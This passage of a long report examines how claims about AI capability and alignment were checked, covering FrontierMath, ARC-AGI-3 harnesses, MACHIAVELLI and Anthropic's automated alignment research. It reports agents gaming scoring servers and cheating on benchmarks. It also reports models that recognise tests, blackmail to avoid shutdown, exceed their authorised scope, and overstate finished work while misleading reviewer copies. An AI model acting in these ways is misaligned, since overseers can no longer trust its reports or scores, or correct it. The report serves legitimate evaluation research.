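Evaluators can avoid some of this work by making cheating harder before the test starts. Sealing off the answers, as Cursor did, is mostly a one-time engineering task, and it makes the automatic score more reliable. It works better for tests of fixing old bugs than for tests of web research. Evaluators can also set tasks that nobody can complete within the rules, so that they can automatically count every pass as cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over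 85% to as little as 1%. Impossible tasks show how readily a model cheats, but not whether it cheated to pass a particular ordinary task.

### The five questions

Developers present pass rates on agent benchmarks as evidence of what their models can do. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly 100% of Cybench and called the benchmark "saturated". Evaluators checked scores like these by auditing transcripts, counting the same runs in different ways, forbidding cheating and blocking access to the answers.

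Anyone who can pay for the models can repeat Dreadnode's or Cursor's tests, and anyone can look for weaknesses in a public benchmark's software. But outsiders need the developer's transcripts to check whether the model cheated in the developer's own runs. None of the four providers in Dreadnode's study that report cybersecurity results says it audited them for cheating. Anthropic did exclude runs with cheating from Opus 4.7's software engineering scores.

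How long a correction took depended on when somebody looked for cheating. METR published its warning together with its estimates. CAISI found cheating in old records, which it had collected for other purposes, only after building a tool to search for it.

In the cybersecurity tests, the honest success rate reached 36.0% under the standard prompt, compared with a raw pass rate of 41.5% under the baseline prompt, so most of the measured ability remained without cheating. On SWE-bench Multilingual, about 40% of Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 remained. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, its full reasoning and the developer's cooperation, but still couldn't determine how much of the apparent progress was real.

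## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, two tests with hidden questions

A model is unlikely to have memorised test questions that its developer has never seen. FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, both rely on this. The best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in March 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored almost 100% on both, though on ARC-AGI-3 only with a harness suited to OpenAI's models. These results are the strongest evidence that people outside the AI companies can verify capability progress.

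### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, and expert mathematicians write its problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The test originally had three tiers of difficulty. Scientific American reported that by April 2025 the project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions, and that he then moved on to a fourth tier of research-level problems.

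Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets the model reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem. The model then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and earns one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. It doesn't have to prove the answer, so a correct guess also earns the point.

Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's current 338 problems and keeps the rest private. Most developers receive the private problems only as requests to their servers while Epoch AI tests their models.

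OpenAI is the exception, because it paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can read all 300 problems and the solutions to 250 of them, but Epoch AI withheld the solutions to the other 50. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 250 than on the 50, that would suggest that the company had used the solutions.

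### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the question sets. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's comparison between an early set of 180 problems and the 290 in its own test. But if the larger set contained the smaller one, this difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, so o3 would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed all 110 added problems.

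The tested and released models also differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, had tested o3 on an earlier puzzle benchmark before the model's release. It said the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. The 25% score may therefore have been accurate for the December model, which customers never got. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick also used a different version from the one Meta released.

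Epoch AI also faced criticism for how it disclosed OpenAI's involvement. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from disclosing this without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then announced the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could read them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the work.

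According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of FrontierMath's problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise. But a company that can read a test can use it to choose between versions of a model without training on it.

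### Errors in 42% of the problems

Keeping questions secret also hides their faults. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which means 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were faulty.

By then, FrontierMath had been public for about a year and a half. Brand and Denain could find faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading 40 of its tasks, but outsiders couldn't read most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show them the problems OpenAI owned.

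The faults mainly lowered scores. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed mostly the same. The faulty version therefore compared models fairly well but understated how much mathematics they could do.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% (by GPT-6 Astra) in September 2026. The last score is from the corrected set and the others are from the original, so they are not strictly comparable.

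The original tier had 50 problems, 48 of them private, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 and removed another seven. If all 19 faulty problems were private and no model could earn a point on them, a perfect mathematician would have scored 29/48, or about 60%. The 48% score from May 2026 (23 correct answers) would then be 79% of the sound problems, and the 5% score from July 2025 would be about 8%.

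The assumption is too strict, because a model may sometimes have given the answer that a faulty key required. Still, the calculation shows that the corrections could account for most of the apparent doubling between May and September. But corrections of this size can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6% over the whole 14 months.

OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't explain the rise either. Anthropic doesn't have that access, and its Claude Fable 5 led the corrected tier in June 2026 with 88%.

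The tier has only 41 private problems left, so each is worth 2.4 points, and GPT-6 Astra's score means that it missed one. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score up to 98%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that the FrontierMath score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. If these are Tier 4 scores, they correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Even when the questions are hidden, a company can choose which of these runs to include in an announcement.

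### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or what the shapes represent.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. Before the launch, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

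People can solve all the games, but a typical person scores below 100% because the baseline leaves out players who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, divides the games into three sets:

- Anyone can play the public games, which show the format but deliberately leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden ones.
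- The foundation uses the *semi-private* games to test commercial models. It must send them to the developers' servers, so it acknowledges a small risk of leaks.
- The fully private games are for the foundation's annual competition, and only a few partners have them.

ARC Prize also has an academic panel that audits its testing, according to its announcement that five AI companies were sponsoring the new benchmark. Sponsorship by the companies under test is a conflict of interest here too, although it is spread across several competitors.

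### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

In the foundation's own tests on the semi-private games, the best score in March 2026 was 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

All of these scores come from the *Standard harness*, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. OpenAI objected to this harness in July, pointing out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

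OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The foundation replied that standard settings keep the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

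In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its *Provider Adapter* harness lets a model use the memory features that its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
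| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the best of six results, but reporting the best one added little, because the worst was 96.7%. Changing the harness mattered far more. It moved the best score by 37 points, compared with 11 to 15 points in Epoch AI's tests of coding models. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

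The right figure for comparing GPT-6 Astra with earlier models is its 62.7% under the Standard harness, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the same harness. TNW admits that its own launch report and many others instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with the adapter. The closest available comparison for the adapter score is Sol's 38.3%, but that comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games, which seem to be easier.

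The 99.9% is better evidence of what a customer can do with GPT-6 Astra, because the adapter uses features that any developer can buy. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The harness contains no strategies for the games, so this result is not a trick of the software. But the foundation says it is not claiming the model has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most human work.

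### Results since September

Models from other companies soon scored almost as high. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% under the Standard harness. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

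If those figures are right, which company is ahead depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points under the Standard harness but trails it by two points in the foundation's table. Scores so close to 100% also leave little room to measure further progress.

Leaked games probably don't explain these results. A general leak should also have helped other models from October and November, but several scored below 6%, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The competition is a stronger check because no developer's server received its games. Faisal reports that all the winning programs run offline and that a team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The team could, however, design its program for this one kind of test.

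### Fresh questions as a check on old ones

New questions can also show whether scores on an old benchmark are sound. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school word problems that matched the public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned the old ones or close copies of them. The leading models' scores barely dropped, so it is unlikely that the new problems were simply harder, though a difference in difficulty would show less in models close to full marks.

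A more recent experiment applied the same idea to the harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-built harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had evidently built their own understanding of the first game into the software. The effect can be this large, though two games are too few to show how often it occurs.

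The result is a reason to discount several claims about the public games. Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% with two Claude models in their own harness, which used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in another harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The official leaderboard bars custom harnesses for this reason.

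### What secrecy leaves open

Hidden questions guard well against the leaks that spoiled MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, and they stop an agent from looking up the answers during the test. They protect less well against training on similar material. A company can generate thousands of puzzle games in the style of the public ones and train a model on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, warns of "new forms of benchmark contamination" that arise when a model has trained on similar tasks without having seen the question itself. Whether such practice counts as cheating or learning depends on how far the skill extends to other tasks, and ARC-AGI-3's designers made the hidden games differ from the public ones partly to test this.

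Hidden questions also don't show whether an ability carries over to real work. TNW reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests at launch, GPT-6 Astra scored around 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long office tasks and lower by about as much on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks. A model can therefore make a huge and genuine advance on unfamiliar games while getting better at some kinds of work and worse at others.

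Because the questions are secret, it is also true that only a few people can check the results. Readers have to trust Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation to guard the questions, mark the answers correctly and treat their sponsors like everyone else. Both organisations have published embarrassing facts about their own tests, which is a reason to trust them, but outsiders can't repeat their work.

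### The five questions

OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. Twenty-one months later, it claimed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation checked such claims by running released models on private questions. Epoch AI also reviewed the questions, and the foundation tested models with different harnesses.

Very few people could have done this, because only Epoch AI and OpenAI hold most of the FrontierMath problems, and only the foundation and a few partners hold the fully private ARC-AGI-3 games. The expense is another barrier, since each of the foundation's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

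Epoch AI corrected o3's score four months after the claim, when it published its test of the released model. The foundation published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day. The errors in FrontierMath itself took about 18 months to become known.

The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the 25% originally claimed. The later claims held up much better. Even if the true starting point on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 8% rather than 5%, nearly all of the rise to 97.6% remains. On ARC-AGI-3, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% was measured with the same harness, on questions the public has never seen.

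## Alignment claims put to the same questions

Alignment scores can mislead in the same ways as capability scores. Anyone with the model and the test can check the claim "Our new model deceived users in 2% of test conversations, down from 10%," but that rate is only a proxy for alignment. The claim "Our new model is honest" is about what the model will do when lying would benefit it and it isn't being watched. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the evidence for it is mostly proxy scores.

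### The 30 games of MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, has an AI agent play text adventures in which each choice leads to a new scene. The agent earns points for certain achievements, and labels on the scenes record whether it killed, stole or spied. In the reported results, agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random, while agents based on language models earned more points than the random agents and did less harm.

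A reader who tried to reproduce the benchmark objected that the comparison used only 30 of the 134 games. The designers had picked games in which points and harm tend to go together, and such a choice alone can produce the result. Suppose training for points changes the harm an agent does by an amount that varies between games, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. The 30 games with the largest increases would still show an average increase of about 13 units.

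The designers disclosed this in one sentence of their paper, which states that they identified 30 games in which agents trained for reward did badly on the ethical measures. Choosing such games is a sensible way to test whether an agent resists temptation, because a game in which good behaviour also earns the most points can't show that. But it makes the headline comparison nearly circular, since the designers chose the games for the pattern they then reported.

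The same reader pointed out that the two kinds of agent had prepared very differently. The reinforcement-learning agents practised each game at least 500 times, and possibly about 8,000. The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of agent is more ethical.

The selected games have since become the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tests, describes it as "thirty games with millions of annotations". When a developer ran recent Claude models on the games in 2026, the models often scored no better than random choice on the ethical measures, although each model played each game at most once. These results are hard to interpret because a model that steals in an adventure story may just be playing the story, and the score can't show whether it would steal in real life.

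### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, with two language models. The weaker model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the stronger one learns from those labels. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

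PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score that the stronger model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

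The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which probably inflated the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions. The agents also used tricks the researchers hadn't predicted. Some trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a separate programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

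They then tested whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best one also succeeded at judging mathematics and code. Another succeeded at mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's own guesses were less reliable. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, because they had the model choose A or B immediately instead of reasoning first. That may be right, but so far the large gain has been shown only on two small Qwen models.

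Performance gap recovered (PGR) is easy to check because the preference data includes the correct labels. It is much harder to check whether a small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising a superhuman system. For example, a misaligned system might have an incentive to mislead its supervisors, which the strong model in this experiment did not have.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

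The paper reports how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. If a model scored 0.4 out of 1 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 50%, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

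| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
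| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

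The claim to have mitigated all ten failures is therefore true, but nearly three-quarters of the gap in sycophancy remained.

The checks were better than in many papers on mathematical reasoning. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method improved the model's score on it in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered. However, some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the agents optimised on some MACHIAVELLI games and the hidden test used others. How the designers chose the games matters less here, because the researchers compared the same model on the same games before and after training.

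They also used Petri, an automated audit in which an auditor model invents a situation meant to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots could affect both the situations and the ratings.

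The claim that safety improved without reducing ability is weaker. Anthropic writes in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But in the appendix to the online version, Chen and colleagues report that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed the researchers' check, which would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some loss is therefore likely, and the researchers say their check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

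The comparison with people also has a baseline problem. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours and couldn't see results and revise, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and don't treat the comparison as a direct one. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

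Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the Petri score, so the result had no independent check like the one the smaller models received.

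A monitor found that the agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and say they didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Agents have no benchmark to improve on for failures that are very rare or that nobody has thought of yet.

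### When a model recognises the test

In an experimental OpenAI training run, signs that the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it behaves otherwise.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share *q* of the others, its measured rate of misbehaviour is (1 − *a*)*q*. With *q* fixed at 10%, raising *a* from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate from 9.8% to 7.9%. The developer would see misbehaviour fall by about a fifth, even though the model behaves no better when it doesn't recognise a test.

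The error could be much larger, because a model recognises some tests more easily than others. The situations most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour, such as a chance to prevent its own shutdown by harming someone, are also the least like everyday work. A model that recognised every such test and few others could get a perfect score on the behaviour that worries people most. A model may also recognise many tests without showing visible signs of it, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

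A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines bad scores less than good ones. A model that breaks a rule during a test has shown that it can break the rule, unless it did so only because it thought the situation was a game. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests were useful because they revealed the fault before customers had the model. The public can't inspect them, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to invent a failure that delayed its product.

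### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and helped write the weak-to-strong paper, thinks current measurements show real progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls how worried he was in early 2025, when reinforcement learning was making models more capable and several had started to cheat on programming tests or deceive people. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

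His main evidence is automated auditing of the kind Petri does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple additions to the training data were often enough to improve alignment by this measure. After one set of changes, the rate of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero in its tests. The term includes behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

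Leike doesn't think evaluation awareness explains this progress. Anthropic's researchers estimated its effect by examining the models' internals, and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 especially likely to recognise tests. Afterwards the model recognised fewer tests and behaved better. If recognition had been hiding bad behaviour, one would expect it to behave worse. This is good evidence about one cause of awareness in one model, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

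He is less optimistic about systems whose output people can't follow. Researchers can still read what today's models write and check whether a score makes sense. With superhuman models, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust". He also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. The team's best guess is that its labelled fuzzy tasks don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

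Leike proposes aiming for something easier than aligning a superintelligence. People would build an automated researcher about as good as themselves, check its work while they still understand it, and let it take on the harder problem. Where its judgement is poor, it could try many ideas and replicate the interesting results. A commenter on the essay replied that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so replication would not expose it. Ordinary tasks such as deciding what to plot also involve fuzzy judgements, which makes those judgements hard to isolate and check.

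Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, reports its author's experience of using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the hard parts, claimed to have finished and played down problems. On the hardest tasks, they sometimes cheated without making this clear. The write-up sometimes misled other copies of the model that were asked to review the work. Anthropic's published assessments had led the author to expect much better behaviour. The author suspects that the company overfitted to its own metrics, although unusual usage probably explains part of the difference.

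This is one person's experience, on tasks chosen partly because they were hard to check. It doesn't contradict Leike's scores, since a model can score better on an audit for blackmail while still exaggerating what it has done. But it shows that "much better aligned" was too broad a description of what the audits had measured. Redwood Research gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but expects similar behaviour to continue on work that even experts find hard to judge.

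### How well researchers agree about research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well models choose the better of two research proposals, a fuzzy task that automated safety research would need. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is counted as right when it prefers the one a particular researcher preferred.

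Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a stated preference only 53% of the time, hardly more than two coins would. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all judgements was 49% afterwards. It rose only when Baig and colleagues discarded most of the judgements:

| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
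| The final 92 pairs, which also have a score gap of at least two points | 77% |

The 77% agreement therefore applies only to pairs of proposals that one confident researcher considered clearly different in quality, not to proposals in general. The filter isn't circular, because it used that researcher's confidence and scores, not whether anyone else agreed. The figure also depends on the method. For most pairs, Baig and colleagues had to compare scores that different people gave to the two proposals. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

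Researchers can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and any two researchers independently identify it with probability *p*. They will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 77% when *p* is about 0.87. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. Researchers who share a mistaken belief can also agree often while being wrong, and the benchmark could not detect the error.

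Claude Fable 5 had the best score of any model tested, at 60%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. The uncertainty is larger still because some proposals appear in several pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Scores were low partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

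These results show that judgements about research are hard to check, but they don't show that alignment research is worse in this respect than capability research. Baig and colleagues didn't ask capability researchers to judge capability proposals, and those researchers might have disagreed just as much. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which careful reading fixes. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, and running the experiment could settle many of these. No experiment would resolve the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

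### The five questions

MACHIAVELLI claimed that agents trained for reward behave less ethically than agents that act at random. Anthropic's researchers claimed that AI agents could outperform people at weak-to-strong supervision and reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. Leike claimed that models had become much better aligned during 2025. Researchers checked these claims with hidden benchmarks, larger models, automated audits and probes of model internals. Outsiders checked them by reading the papers closely and using the models for difficult work.

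Anyone could examine MACHIAVELLI because its games and code are public. Anthropic has released the code for both of its experiments with automated researchers, and most of the models trained in those experiments are open. Only Anthropic could test the methods on its production models or remove a dataset from Opus 4.5's training, and only OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra before release.

Several corrections were published with the original claims. Wen and colleagues reported the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 alongside the 0.97 result, and Chen and colleagues included the falling instruction scores in their appendix. The original MACHIAVELLI paper included the rule for choosing the 30 games, yet those games were still the standard set three years later. Redwood Research published its account of Opus 4.5 about five months after the model's release.

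Much of the progress on proxies held up under these questions. All ten of the August methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The best weak-to-strong method worked on two further tasks, although another method gave no measurable gain on a production model. The general claim drawn from MACHIAVELLI has little support without the other 104 games. It is still unknown how much of the improvement would last when a model had something to gain by misbehaving and didn't suspect a test.

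## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Developers and outsiders checked these fifteen claims about AI progress. The last four concern alignment.

| Claim | Check | Who could run it | Time to correction | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on LMArena | New votes on the released model | Anyone could compare the versions; LMArena reran the vote | A week | 32nd place |
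| Open-RS3 scores 46.7% on AIME 2024 | Repeated runs under equal conditions | Anyone who could rent a GPU | About a month | No measurable gain over R1-Distill |
| Mixed-policy training beats the usual sequence | Repairing the baseline and retraining | A group with a supercomputer | About a year | No lead in mathematics |
| Random rewards add 21.4 points on MATH-500 | Better starting scores, truncated questions, new problems | Anyone with a suitable GPU | About a month for the leak; cause still disputed | About 6.5 points |
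| RLVR teaches models to solve new problems | Hundreds of tries by the base model | Anyone with the base model | Unsettled | Higher accuracy, but little sign of new ability on familiar mathematics |
| SWE-bench scores measure software engineering | Task audits, questioning models, maintainers' reviews | Anyone for a sample, few for a full audit | 18 months for Verified, 10 for Pro | About half the recorded success rate, on METR's adjusted measure |
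| IQuest-Coder beats much larger models | Reading its test records | Anyone | Days | 76.2%, still competitive |
| Models pass 41.5% of cybersecurity runs | Reading transcripts and forbidding cheating | Anyone who could pay for the runs | Whenever somebody looked | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol can do very long tasks | Counting cheated runs in three ways | METR, with OpenAI's help | Published with the estimates | Unknown: 11 to over 270 hours |
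| o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath | Private problems, released model | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Four months | About 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra tops FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden questions | The tests' keepers | Launch day for ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly all on FrontierMath; 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness |
| Agents trained for reward behave worse than random ones | Reading how MACHIAVELLI's designers chose the games | Anyone | Disclosed at once, but the games stayed in use | Little, without the other 104 games |
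| AI agents close 97% of the weak-to-strong gap | Other tasks and a production model | Anyone for open models, Anthropic for its own | Published with the claim | Success on two more tasks; no measurable gain from another method in production |
| Training reduces ten kinds of misbehaviour | Hidden benchmarks, larger models, automated audits | Anyone for open models, Anthropic for its own | Published with the claim | Gains on a hidden benchmark in all ten cases |
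| Claude models became much better aligned in 2025 | Audits, model internals, long use | Customers for use, Anthropic for internals | About five months | Better audit scores, but exaggerated reports on hard tasks |

### Access to weights, data and transcripts

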